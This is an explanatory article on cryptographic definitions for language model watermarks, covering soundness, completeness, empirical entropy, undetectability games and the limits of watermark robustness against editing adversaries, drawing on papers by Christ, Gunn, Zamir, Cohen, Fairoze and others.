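# Cryptographic Security Definitions for Language Model Watermarks

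## Language models as random samplers, and the terms of provable security

A watermark for a language model is a hidden signal in the text it generates. Readers see ordinary prose, but anyone with the secret key can run a short program on the text to find out, with high confidence, whether the model produced it. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it now watermarks the text of its model Claude. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) links this change to Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires disclosure of generated or manipulated content. Anthropic said that text a person wrote and Claude only proofread may carry the mark, and that very short or heavily rewritten text may not show it.

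Statements like these are vague about details such as how short is too short and what kind of rewriting counts as heavy. Since 2023, a number of cryptographers have tried to replace them with exact ones. As in work on encryption, they define what a watermarking scheme must achieve and against which attackers, then prove that a given scheme meets the definition. The definitions cover text quality, false alarms, missed detections, resistance to editing and resistance to forgery. They all use a small technical vocabulary and depend on the fact that language models generate text partly at random.

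### The model as a sampler

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. GPT-4 has a set of about 100,000. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of the word "watermarking", which is made up of the tokens "water", "mark" and "ing". *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) defines the model as a deterministic algorithm that takes a prompt and the tokens x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ of the response so far, and outputs a probability distribution pᵢ over the whole token set. A program then draws the next token xᵢ at random from pᵢ, appends it to the response and calls the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the text. A response is therefore a random variable, and a single prompt can lead to an enormous number of different responses.

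In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained that at OpenAI, where he was then working, the neural network likewise computed the distribution and the company's server sampled from it. He proposed to leave the network alone and change only the source of randomness in the sampling.

Suppose that in a weather report the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each (the two words come from Anthropic's explanation of its watermark). A server would normally choose between them at random. Aaronson's server instead uses a secret key to assign a random-looking number between 0 and 1 to every short run of tokens. It compares the numbers for the runs that would end in "overcast" and "grey", and picks the word with the larger one. To someone without the key, each word still comes up half the time. Someone with the key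 can recompute the number for every run in the finished text and take the average.

The strength of this signal depends on the length of the text and how often the server can choose between tokens. In 300 tokens written without the key, the numbers average about 1/2, with a standard deviation of 1/60. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so if the server had chosen all 300 tokens between two equal candidates, the average would be near 2/3, ten standard deviations too high. Real text offers fewer free choices. If only one token in five came from such a choice and the model left no alternative at the others, the average would be about 0.533, two standard deviations too high, and roughly one unwatermarked text in 44 would score that high by chance. At 1,200 tokens, the gap would grow to four standard deviations. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to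 give a reasonable signal in OpenAI's prototype. His actual rule also covers candidates with unequal probabilities.

A watermark cannot be embedded where the model has no real choice of token. After "2+2=", for example, almost all the probability falls on one token, as Aaronson notes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026). The detection program needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) make this a requirement, since a teacher checking a suspicious essay does not have the prompt.

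A company could also store everything its model writes and check suspicious texts against that record. Aaronson considered this in 2022 and raised two difficulties. Any answer could reveal how other people use the model, and the database cannot distinguish text that only the model would have written from text that anybody might produce, such as a list of the first hundred primes.

### Security parameters and negligible chances

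The scheme above works only if the keyed numbers look random to everyone without the key. No scheme with a finite key can guarantee this against an adversary with unlimited time, who could try every key. Trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ or so possible 128-bit keys would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys per second. Cryptographers therefore limit the adversary's time relative to a number λ, the *security parameter*. Christ and colleagues suggest thinking of λ as the length of the key.

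A *probabilistic polynomial-time (PPT) adversary* is any algorithm that may make random choices and whose running time stays below some polynomial in λ. An attack that takes λ³ steps qualifies, but one that tries all 2^λ keys does not.

A PPT adversary can guess a key at random and be right with probability 2^(−λ), so a security definition has to allow some chance of failure. It allows only *negligible* chances, where a function of λ is negligible if, for every constant c, it is smaller than λ^(−c) once λ is large enough. Definitions use this threshold because an adversary who repeats an attack polynomially many times, say λ⁵, with a negligible chance of success each time, still has only a negligible chance overall.

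A negligible function can be larger at a practical key length than one that is not negligible, so "negligible" does not mean "too small to matter", as newcomers tend to assume. The function λ⁻¹⁰ is not negligible, since λ⁻¹¹ is smaller at every λ above 1, yet at λ = 128, a common key length, it equals 2⁻⁷⁰, less than one in a billion trillion. The function 2^(−√λ) is negligible, because √λ eventually outgrows any multiple of log λ, but at λ = 128 it is about 2^(−11.3), or 4 in 10,000.

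| λ | λ⁻¹⁰ (not negligible) | 2^(−√λ) (negligible) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2⁻⁷⁰ | about 2^(−11.3) |
| 1,024 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻³² |
| 16,384 | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁸ |
| 65,536 | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁵⁶ |

The negligible function is the smaller of the two only when λ exceeds about 20,500, a key length that nobody uses for this purpose. So "negligible" describes how a quantity shrinks as λ grows, not how large it is at a given λ. By itself, a theorem that guarantees a negligible false-alarm rate still allows a detector to flag about 400 of every million human essays at the key length used in practice.

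### Oracles, games and pseudorandom functions

Cryptographers usually assume that the adversary knows every algorithm in a scheme and lacks only the secret key. The adversary has *oracle access* to an algorithm that runs with that key, which means it can send inputs and see outputs but cannot observe the computation. A person who types prompts into a chatbot has oracle access to a language model. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) defines a formal model in which the adversary writes a query on one tape and the answer appears on another in a single step, so the oracle's running time does not count toward the adversary's. An adversary is *adaptive* if each query may depend on the answers to earlier ones.

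A *security game* specifies what the adversary may do and when it wins. In many games, the adversary interacts with one of two oracles without knowing which, then outputs a bit. Its *advantage* is the gap between its probability of outputting 1 with the first oracle and with the second. An adversary that ignores its oracle has advantage 0, whether it always outputs 1 or flips a coin.

The random-looking numbers of the watermark come from a *pseudorandom function*, or PRF, and its definition is a game of this form. Take a family of efficiently computable functions F_sk, one for each λ-bit key sk, all with the same input and output lengths. The family is a PRF if, for every PPT distinguisher D,

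Adv(D) = |Pr[D outputs 1 with oracle F_sk] − Pr[D outputs 1 with oracle f]| ≤ negl(λ),

where sk is a random key, f is a function drawn at random from all functions with those input and output lengths, and negl(λ) stands for some negligible function. A truly random function on 128-bit inputs would need a table with 2¹²⁸ rows. A PRF replaces the table by a 16-byte key, and no efficient user of the oracle notices the difference.

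The function F_sk(x) = sk ⊕ x, the bitwise XOR of the key and the input, fails this definition, even though its output on any single input is perfectly random. A distinguisher can query two different inputs and XOR the outputs. With F_sk the key cancels and the result is always the XOR of the two inputs, while with a random function this happens with probability 2^(−λ). The distinguisher's advantage is therefore 1 − 2^(−λ), close to the maximum of 1.

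PRFs exist if and only if one-way functions do. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that a PPT adversary given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible probability of finding an input with that output. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large random primes, since nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography would fail without them, so a watermark designer can hardly hope for a weaker assumption.

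A *random oracle* is a stronger idealisation than a PRF. It is a truly random function that everyone, including the adversary, can query, whereas a PRF provides security only while its key stays secret. Proofs use random oracles to model public hash functions such as SHA-256. This is a heuristic, because a real hash function has a short public description, unlike a random function. Cryptographers have built artificial schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. In their preprint, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) first present a simplified watermark that assumes a random oracle, then remove the assumption.

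### From hidden messages to watermarked text

The security games now used for language model watermarks come from two older subjects. One is steganography, which means hiding the existence of a message. In 1983 Simmons posed it as a problem about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) turned this story into a game. The warden may draw as many ordinary letters as he likes from the "channel", the probability distribution of innocent correspondence. He also gets a second oracle, which is either Alice's encoder, hiding whatever messages he submits, or a sampler that returns ordinary letters of the same length. His advantage is the gap defined above.

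In simplified form, their scheme hides one bit per letter. Alice draws a letter from the channel and applies a PRF, with a key she shares with Bob, to the letter and a running counter. The PRF returns one bit. If it equals the bit she wants to send, she sends the letter; if not, she draws a second letter and sends it whatever its bit. Bob applies the same PRF and reads the right bit about three times in four, and an error-correcting code corrects the errors.

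The proof that the warden learns nothing is a *reduction*, an argument that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a successful attack on something simpler, in this case the PRF. From any warden, we can build a distinguisher that runs the warden, plays Alice for him, uses its own oracle wherever Alice would use the keyed function, and outputs the warden's bit. If the oracle is the PRF, the warden sees exactly Alice's letters. If it is a random function, Alice's test on the first letter is a fair coin flip independent of the letter's content, so the letters she sends are distributed exactly like ordinary ones. The distinguisher's advantage against the PRF therefore equals the warden's advantage against the scheme. If every PPT distinguisher has a negligible advantage against the PRF, then every PPT warden has a negligible advantage against Alice.

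Hopper and colleagues stated this result with explicit quantities for running time, number of queries and advantage. A bound in that style gives a number at λ = 128 once there is a figure for the PRF. They also claimed that secure steganography is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) argue in *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* that secure steganography does not necessarily imply one-way functions. The other direction, that one-way functions suffice for secure steganography, still holds, and it is the one that matters for building schemes.

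The other subject is digital watermarking of pictures, music and film. Schemes were often broken almost as soon as they were proposed, partly because hardly anyone had defined security. *From Weak to Strong Watermarking* (Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, 2007) compares a real scheme with an ideal one that keeps a list of every object it has marked and flags anything similar to an entry. Aaronson later considered much the same database and decided against it. The adversary can ask for objects to be marked and query the detector, and it receives freshly marked challenge objects. It wins by producing either an object close to a challenge that the detector doesn't flag, or an object that the detector flags even though it isn't close to anything the scheme has marked.

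They also showed that the choice of similarity notion can be enough to rule out security. If the objects are random bit strings, similar strings differ in at most δ places, and marking changes at most δ bits, then some efficient adversary wins with probability at least 1/2^(δ+1). For δ = 3, this is 1/16. Even if δ grows as fast as log λ, the probability is still at least one over a polynomial, which is not negligible.

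Neither framework applies to language models unchanged. The 2007 scheme starts from a finished object and must return something close to it, but generated text has no original for the marked version to resemble, only the distribution from which the server was about to draw. The natural requirement is that this distribution should look the same with the watermark as without it, and Christ and colleagues observe that the steganography game, adapted to language models, provides this definition. The assumption about the channel is harder to adapt. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn need every block of communication to contain some randomness, but a user can ask a chatbot to recite the alphabet, which leaves almost none. Their encoder can only sample from the channel, whereas a watermarking program receives the exact probabilities pᵢ at each step, so it can measure how much randomness has gone into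 the text so far and wait until there is enough before embedding the mark.

The first language model schemes came before the definitions. Aaronson developed his in the autumn of 2022 and never published a paper on it, though Google DeepMind later deployed something very similar in its Gemini text models, and Anthropic's watermark descends from that. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the first scheme with any formal guarantee. Both schemes apply a PRF to the last few tokens to steer the next one. According to Christ and colleagues, the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues shifts the model's distribution by a bounded amount, while Aaronson's keeps the distribution indistinguishable from the original only if no two outputs share a run of tokens as long as the one fed to the PRF. A user who sends the same prompt many times will soon break that condition. Christ, Gunn and Zamir wrote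 their definitions for a user who may send any prompts they choose, including the same one many times. They consider these definitions their main contribution, more than the scheme that meets them.

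## Key generation, watermarking and verification: what the three algorithms must do

Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms, and most later papers keep this form but change the names. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) call them Gen, Wat and Ver. Other papers use Setup or KeyGen for Gen, and Detect for Ver.

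- Gen generates the keys. Its only input is the security parameter, which papers write as 1^λ, a string of λ ones, so that "polynomial in the length of the input" means polynomial in λ.
- Wat holds the watermarking key sk. It takes a prompt and outputs a response. It replaces the ordinary sampling program, so a user who types a prompt receives Wat's response.
- Ver holds the verification key vk. It takes any text at all and outputs yes or no. Ver "flags" a text when it outputs yes.

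As in Aaronson's scheme, Wat receives the model's probabilities for every token, while Ver receives neither these nor the prompt. The probability of "grey", for example, might be one half in a weather report but nearly 1 if the user had asked the model to repeat a sentence about a grey sky. Ver cannot recover this probability because it depends on the prompt, so it has to look for the signal at every position, including those where only one token was possible and Wat could not embed anything.

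In their own scheme, Gen outputs a single secret key that Wat and Ver share, so only the provider, or someone the provider trusts, can check a text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this may not be enough. A person who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to send the summary to the provider. And a court deciding whether a company's model produced some text can hardly rely on that company's answer. Publishing the shared key would solve both problems, but then anybody could put the watermark on text that the model never produced. The paper's Gen instead outputs two keys, as in a digital signature scheme, where one key signs documents and another checks the signatures. The provider keeps sk, and everyone receives vk and can run Ver.

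Other variants change what Wat embeds or what the key holder can read from a text. Cohen and colleagues define schemes that carry a message and schemes that identify the user who prompted the model. Lin and colleagues add an algorithm that recovers the original passage.

| Variant | Keys | Input to Wat | What a text yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-key (Christ and colleagues) | one key for Wat and Ver | a prompt | yes or no |
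| Public-key (Fairoze and colleagues) | secret sk for Wat, public vk for Ver | a prompt | yes or no, for anyone who asks |
| Message-embedding (Cohen and colleagues) | one secret key | a prompt and a message of L bits | the message, with a blank for each unreadable bit |
| Multi-user (Cohen and colleagues) | one secret key | a prompt and a user's identity | yes or no from Ver, a set of users from a fourth algorithm, Trace |
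| Recoverable (Lin and colleagues) | sk for Wat, a public or secret vk | a prompt | a list of passages from the model's responses that the text resembles |

A provider can get a yes-or-no scheme from a richer variant by always embedding the same message, or by counting any non-empty list of recovered passages as a yes. Cohen and colleagues still keep Ver separate from Trace, because detection can be faster than tracing and can work on shorter texts. They require the two to be consistent: if Ver outputs no, Trace must not accuse anyone.

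### Useless schemes that meet some of the requirements

Three algorithms can fit this description and still be useless. Suppose Wat is the unmodified model and Ver always outputs yes. Users cannot notice any change in the model, and Ver detects every response, even after heavy editing, but it also flags all human-written text. If Ver always outputs no instead, it never raises a false alarm but detects nothing.

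A scheme that adds a random label does better. Gen draws 128 random bits as the key, Wat appends them to each response, and Ver checks whether a text ends with them. Ver then detects every unedited response and flags a given human text with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The label has to be random because if Wat appended the words "written by an AI", Ver would flag a human essay ending in those words regardless of the key. But readers can see even a random label, and can delete it or paste it into other text.

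Finally, Wat could ignore the prompt and always output the same long codeword of an error-correcting code. Ver could recognise this output even after heavy editing, but the language model would be useless. Cohen and colleagues say they require undetectability to rule out such schemes.

Each of these schemes lacks at least one of three properties. The detector that always outputs yes is not *sound*, and the one that always outputs no is not *complete*. The label and the codeword violate *undetectability*, the requirement that no efficient user without the key can tell Wat from the original model. Any two of the three properties are easy to achieve together.

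### Soundness: the text comes first, then the key

Christ and colleagues call a scheme sound if, for every text x whose length is at most polynomial in λ,

Pr[Ver_sk(x) = yes] ≤ negl(λ),

where the probability is over the key sk that Gen draws. The text is arbitrary, but it must not depend on the key. We can think of someone writing x and locking it in a drawer before the provider runs Gen.

Soundness fixes a text first and then bounds the proportion of keys under which Ver flags it. If the order were reversed, the definition would require that, for a typical key, Ver flags no text at all. No useful scheme could meet this requirement, because once a key exists, some texts carry its watermark and Ver has to flag them. With the random label, Ver flags infinitely many texts under every key, but it flags any given text under at most one key in 2¹²⁸.

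The bound extends to large collections of texts. Suppose that at some key length the probability is at most 2⁻⁶⁰ for each text, and that 2⁴⁰ texts, about a trillion, exist when the provider runs Gen. Then the probability that Ver flags at least one of them is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This follows from adding the probabilities, so it holds even if many of the texts resemble each other. The bound also covers texts written after the provider draws the key, as long as they don't depend on it. Lin and colleagues point out that this condition restricts an adversary's information, not its computing power, so existing schemes usually achieve soundness even against adversaries with unlimited time.

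However, everyone who has read a watermarked response has seen text that depends on the key. Lin and colleagues describe an honest user who reads the model's answer and rewrites it thoroughly. The new text may still be correlated with the key, and soundness does not bound the probability that Ver flags it. As generated text spreads, even people who never use a language model may pick up phrases that correlate with a key. Soundness also offers no protection against someone who studies many responses in order to produce a false positive. Lin and colleagues note that a developer who only wants to keep a model's own output out of its training data can tolerate a few such errors, since losing some human texts does little harm. Accusing a student or identifying the source of harmful text requires a stronger guarantee, against adversaries whose text may depend on the key. Fairoze and colleagues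 use "soundness" for a property of this stronger kind, so the term can have different meanings in different papers.

### Empirical entropy and completeness

Soundness limits which of Wat's responses Ver can be required to flag. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the Gettysburg Address. The text is older than any watermarking key, so for almost every key, Ver must not flag it. If a user asks a model for the address and Wat answers correctly, Ver must not flag the response either, because it is the same string. A definition of completeness must therefore exempt responses in which the model had little choice.

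Christ and colleagues measure choice by *empirical entropy*. For a response x to a given prompt, it is

H_e(x) = −log₂ Pr[Model(prompt) = x].

The model generates tokens one at a time, so the probability of x is the product of the token probabilities pᵢ(xᵢ), and the empirical entropy is the sum of −log₂ pᵢ(xᵢ). A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, one with probability 0.99 adds about 0.015 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 adds about 10 bits. If a model recites a 300-token speech and gives each correct token probability 0.999, the recitation has about 0.43 bits of empirical entropy. If it writes a weather report of the same length in which one token in five is a fair choice between two words and every other token has probability 1, the report has 60 bits.

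A scheme is *b(L)-complete*, for some function b of the text length L, if for every prompt of polynomial length

Pr[Ver_sk(x) = no and H_e(x) ≥ b(|x|)] ≤ negl(λ),

where Gen draws sk, Wat_sk generates x from the prompt, and |x| is the length of x. The empirical entropy in this formula refers to the original model, not to Wat. It appears only in the definition, and Ver never has to compute it.

The formula bounds the probability that the response has enough entropy and Ver misses it. If high-entropy responses to some prompt occur only with negligible probability, Ver may miss them all and the scheme is still complete. The definition also covers only a single response to a prompt that does not depend on the key. Cohen and colleagues object that real users send many prompts and refine them as they go. In their version, an adversary queries Wat as often as it likes and then submits any one of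 the responses, which Ver must flag if it has enough entropy.

A scheme with a smaller b is better. The main construction of Christ and colleagues has b(L) proportional to λ√L. Ver adds up a score over the whole text. In unwatermarked text, that score fluctuates randomly by an amount that grows like √L, so the watermark's signal must grow at least that fast to be detectable. A text four times as long needs twice the total entropy, which is half as much per token.

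*Substring completeness* covers the common case where someone quotes only part of a response. The empirical entropy of a passage is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model writes that passage, given the prompt and everything before it in the response. A scheme is b(L)-substring-complete if, except with negligible probability, Ver flags every contiguous passage of the response whose length is L and whose empirical entropy is at least b(L). Because this must hold for all passages at once, a user who searches a finished response for a passage that Ver misses will almost certainly find none with enough entropy. Christ and colleagues also achieve this, with b(L) again proportional to λ√L but with a constant twice as large. If the user changes a word in the middle of a passage, the guarantee no longer covers the whole passage, although the unchanged pieces on either side may still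 qualify.

### Why average entropy is the wrong measure

Christ and colleagues show that attaching the condition to the model instead of the response doesn't work, although it would be simpler. Ver would then have to flag responses whenever the Shannon entropy of the model's output is high enough. This entropy is the average of the empirical entropy over all responses to a prompt.

High Shannon entropy does not guarantee that a watermark can be detected. One counterexample is a model that ignores its prompt. With probability 1 − ε it outputs an empty response, and otherwise it writes a uniformly random string of b/ε bits. Its Shannon entropy is at least ε · b/ε = b. With ε = 1/1,000 and b = 1,000, the random string has a million bits and the output's entropy exceeds 1,000 bits, but 999 out of 1,000 responses are empty. By soundness, Ver flags the empty response with only negligible probability.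 By undetectability, Wat must output the empty response about as often as the model does. So Ver can flag at most about one response in 1,000 in any such scheme. Raising b makes the rare string longer but leaves this limit unchanged, so no threshold on average entropy can guarantee detection.

Completeness applies only to responses with enough empirical entropy. An empty response has about 0.0014 bits and a long one has slightly more than a million, so Ver must detect the watermark in the long one but need not in the empty one.

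Some definitions still use average entropy. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) defines an entropy bound for a model as the expected conditional entropy of the token at a random position in the text. A model that outputs a fixed text of n tokens half of the time, and otherwise chooses each token by a fair coin flip, averages about half a bit per token however large n is. But the fixed text has a total empirical entropy of only 1 bit, so no sound scheme can watermark it.

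### How much entropy a scheme needs

Christ and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the entropy of the responses that a scheme can mark undetectably. Suppose a scheme is sound and, for some prompt, Wat has probability at least 1/poly(λ) of outputting a response that Ver flags and whose empirical entropy is at most t. Then someone without the key can distinguish Wat from the original model using about exp(t) · poly(λ) queries and a similar amount of time.

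A response with empirical entropy at most t has probability at least 2^(−t) under the model, so at most 2^t such responses exist. The distinguisher sends the same prompt repeatedly and estimates how often each of them appears. Since the scheme is sound, Ver almost never flags the model's own responses. If Ver flags a noticeable share of Wat's responses, then Wat must produce some of them more often than the model would, and the distinguisher will detect the difference with enough samples.

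A toy scheme shows how the two requirements conflict. A prompt has 2⁴⁰ equally likely answers, each with an empirical entropy of 40 bits. Wat uses its key to select a secret set of 2²⁰ answers and always responds with one of them, and Ver flags exactly the answers in the set. Ver then catches every response from Wat, and it flags an answer chosen without the key with probability 2⁻²⁰. But a user who repeats the prompt can expect a repeated answer after about 1,300 attempts, compared with about 1.3 million for the original model. A larger set would delay the first repetition but cause more false alarms. With 2^t equally likely answers and a false-alarm rate of 2^(−s), the set has 2^(t−s) answers and repetitions begin after roughly 2^((t−s)/2) queries. To delay repetitions until about 2⁶⁴ queries with s = 128, the scheme needs answers with 256 bits of entropy.

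If t grows no faster than log λ, exp(t) is polynomial in λ, so no sound and undetectable scheme can mark responses with so little entropy. For larger t, the same attack takes more than polynomial time. The limit applies to the total entropy of a response, so a long enough text can exceed it even if each token carries only a fraction of a bit. The theorem therefore does not determine how little entropy per token a scheme can work with.

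### Entropy conditions in other papers

Cohen and colleagues found five entropy measures in the papers they reviewed and described them as seemingly incomparable. The measures differ in where the randomness has to be and in what goes wrong without it.

Fairoze and colleagues assume that every block of ℓ consecutive tokens comes from distributions with a *min-entropy* of at least α, whatever the prompt. Min-entropy is the empirical entropy of the most likely outcome, so under this assumption the model never writes any particular block with probability above 2^(−α). This lets them define completeness by length alone, so Ver must flag every response with more than a certain number of tokens. The assumption fails, however, when a user asks the model to recite the alphabet. Their proof that users cannot distinguish Wat from the model also relies on this assumption. In contrast, the schemes of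 Christ and colleagues remain sound and undetectable for every model and prompt, and low entropy only causes missed detections. In practice, Fairoze and colleagues use an error-correcting code to tolerate a fixed number of low-entropy stretches.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, use empirical entropy for whole responses and for passages, as Christ, Gunn and Zamir do. Their scheme can survive changes scattered throughout the text, but it requires more entropy per token. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, work out how much. The scheme operates on bits, and a simple encoding turns each token into about log₂|T| bits, where |T| is the number of possible tokens (about 17 bits for GPT-4). A constant fraction of these bits must be uncertain, so a constant fraction of the tokens must carry entropy on the order of log |T|.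 Golowich and Moitra's 2024 scheme works on tokens directly and survives insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. It requires a token set that grows with the security parameter, and the entropy it requires per token grows too.

| Scheme | What the text needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | order of λ√L bits in total, in a response or unbroken passage of length L | Ver may miss it |
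| Fairoze and colleagues | min-entropy of at least α in every block of ℓ tokens | users may be able to notice the watermark |
| Christ and Gunn | order of log \|T\| bits in a constant fraction of the tokens of a long passage | Ver may miss it |
| Golowich and Moitra | at least the order of log λ bits in a constant fraction of the tokens of a long passage | Ver may miss it |
| Mazor and colleagues | 1 bit in a constant fraction of the tokens of a long passage | Ver may miss it |

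### Watermarking with one bit per token

Ordinary language contains many tokens with little entropy, so requiring entropy on the order of log |T| per token is a serious restriction. The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoids this requirement and works even when the entropy per token shrinks towards zero as the text grows, but only if a long passage survives unchanged. Mazor and colleagues show that a scheme can combine low entropy per token with resistance to scattered random edits, under assumptions that vary with the type of edit.

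In their model, the number of possible tokens and the maximum length of a response are at most polynomial in λ. A secure scheme must be sound and undetectable in the sense above. They promise detection only for responses that contain a sufficiently long passage in which at least a fraction δ of the tokens each had a probability of at most one half under the model (an empirical entropy of at least 1 bit).

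The scheme uses a *pseudorandom code*, an error-correcting code whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. Gen draws a key for the code and a number of random functions that map each token to 0 or 1. Wat then generates the response in blocks, with a fresh codeword and a different function for each block, and each token carries one bit of the codeword:

1. Wat draws two candidate tokens independently from the model's distribution.
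2. If the function maps the two candidates to different bits, Wat outputs the one that matches the current bit of the codeword.
3. If it maps them to the same bit, Wat outputs one of the two at random.

Ver applies the functions to stretches of the text and checks whether any of the resulting bit strings decodes to a codeword.

This is undetectable. Suppose first that the codeword consists of truly random bits, and consider a token that the model outputs with probability p. With probability p², both candidates are this token, and Wat outputs it. With probability 2p(1 − p), exactly one candidate is this token, and Wat outputs it half of the time. Wat therefore outputs the token with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as the original model. Real codewords only look random, but a user who could tell Wat from the model could also tell codewords from random bits, which contradicts the definition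 of the code.

However, Wat embeds the codeword very unreliably. Where the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each, the two candidates differ half of the time, and a random function separates the two words half of the time. So Wat controls the bit only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the bit is right half of the time by chance, so the error rate is 3/8. At tokens with no entropy, the error rate is 1/2. If a fraction δ of the tokens are like the weather example, about 1/2 − δ/8 of the bits in the embedded codeword are wrong before anyone edits the text. Because Wat uses the same function for a whole block, the errors are not independent, and the proof gives only a weaker bound. For each block, with probability at least 1/4 over the choice of function, the error rate is at most 1/2 − δ/16, apart from a negligible chance of failure.

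The main theorem concerns an editor who replaces each token independently with some probability below one half. Before seeing the text, the editor chooses a distribution of replacements for each possible token, such as a list of synonyms or a black bar. Ver still detects the watermark if the response has a qualifying passage λ code blocks long. The theorem needs a code that corrects errors in any pattern, up to a rate just short of one half. Christ and Gunn constructed such codes under the assumption that *learning parity with noise* is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms. The problem is to find a secret string of bits from the parities of many random subsets of those bits, with some of the parities flipped at random. Its hardness is a long-studied and standard assumption in cryptography, although the subexponential version is stronger than the usual one.

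The theorem holds only for very long texts. If one token in five has a bit of entropy and the editor replaces one token in four, the theorem requires a code that corrects errors in up to 49.7% of positions, while a random string disagrees with a codeword in about 50%. With a block shorter than about 29,000 tokens, at least 16% of random bit strings would lie within that distance of a given codeword. The decoder would have to accept them, so the code could not be sound. The theorem also requires λ such blocks, so for λ = 128 the qualifying passage would need at least 3.7 million tokens. The constants come from a proof designed for generality, and a detector might well do better in practice, but the theorem guarantees nothing for an essay-length text.

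Deletions are harder to handle because they shift all the tokens after them. Mazor and colleagues extend the result to editors who also delete tokens at random, at any constant rate below 100%, but only for prompts that they call "natural". For a natural prompt, each token has the same probability of carrying a wrong bit after embedding and substitution, independently of the other tokens. This heuristic assumption seems hard to check for a real prompt. They show that it would be unnecessary given a binary pseudorandom code that withstands arbitrary substitutions together with random deletions, but no such code is known.

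A further theorem covers an adversary who can see the text and edit a small constant fraction of it, wherever it likes. The low-entropy condition must then hold for a constant fraction of the maximum output length, since otherwise the adversary could concentrate its edits on the one passage that qualifies. The result depends on the "permuted codes" conjecture, which is recent and much less tested than learning parity with noise. The tolerated fraction of edits is also tiny and roughly proportional to the fourth power of δ, so a text with half as many qualifying tokens tolerates about one sixteenth as many edits.

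Part of this weakness is unavoidable. Mazor and colleagues consider a response of 2L tokens, each of which is "Zero" or "One" with probability one half. An adversary who may change L tokens can turn the response into any of at least half of all possible sequences, because for every sequence, either it or the sequence with every token flipped is within L changes of the response. If Ver leaves any of these reachable sequences unflagged, the adversary can remove the watermark by choosing that one. If Ver flags them all, it flags a random sequence with probability at least one half, so the scheme is not sound. So when each token carries one bit, no sound scheme can withstand an adversary who can replace half of the tokens.

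## Undetectability: telling the watermarked model from the original

Soundness and completeness describe what the key holder can learn from a text, while undetectability requires that no one else can tell the watermarked model from the original. Christ and colleagues define it by adapting the game between the warden and Alice.

### The game

The player is a *distinguisher* D, a PPT algorithm that represents a curious user. D has the descriptions of Gen, Wat and Ver but not the key.

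1. A challenger runs Gen and keeps the key sk.
2. D gets oracle access to the original model.
3. D also gets a challenge oracle, which is either the original model again or Wat with the key sk. The key stays the same for the whole game.
4. D sends prompts to both oracles in any order, and may choose each prompt after reading all the earlier responses.
5. D outputs 0 or 1.

The scheme is undetectable if, for every PPT distinguisher D,

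|Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Wat_sk) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ),

where the brackets list D's two oracles and the second probability is also over the choice of sk.

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, specify that the original model's oracle returns the probability of each possible next token, whereas the challenge oracle returns only finished text. D can therefore calculate exactly how likely the original model was to write any response it receives. If the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each, D knows this and only has to count how often each word appears in the challenge oracle's responses.

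The definition gives the distinguisher D access to the original model so that the key is the only secret. The guarantee should hold even if the provider has published the model's weights or sold the model for a year without a watermark. It then also holds for ordinary chatbot users, who have much less access than D.

D may send any prompts because real users can. Some prompts force two outputs to share a long run of tokens, which makes Aaronson's scheme detectable. D can do this by asking the model twice to repeat a paragraph and then continue it.

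### What the game implies about quality

Christ and colleagues observe that an undetectable watermark must leave the quality of the text unchanged, since a difference in quality would reveal the watermark. Suppose an efficient program rates each response between 0 and 1, for example by running generated code and reporting the share of tests it passes. If the average rating for some prompt were 0.02 lower with the watermark, D could send that prompt to the challenge oracle, rate the response and output 1 with probability equal to the rating. Its advantage would be 0.02, which is not negligible. So no efficient program can find a prompt and an efficient way of rating responses for which the two averages differ by more than a negligible amount.

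These averages are over keys as well as responses, so a single query can miss a change in quality that depends on the key. If Wat wrote better code under half of the keys and equally worse code under the other half, the average would not change, but each provider has only one key, so half of all providers would be selling a worse product. D can detect this by querying repeatedly. If about half the programs normally pass and the watermark moves the pass rate by 0.02 in either direction, 10,000 responses from each oracle show a gap of nearly three standard errors. Repeated queries also cover measures that depend on several responses, such as the number of different answers to the same question.

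The guarantee does not cover measures that use the key. If the provider of a secret-key scheme publishes sk, anyone can run Ver on a few long responses and recognise the watermarked model, so the scheme is no longer undetectable. Christ and colleagues point out that quality is still unaffected as long as its definition does not depend on sk, so the code tests give the same results as before. But Wat's text would do worse than the original model's in a search engine that ran Ver with the published key and ranked flagged pages lower. Letting users query Ver without seeing the key is an intermediate case that needs its own definitions.

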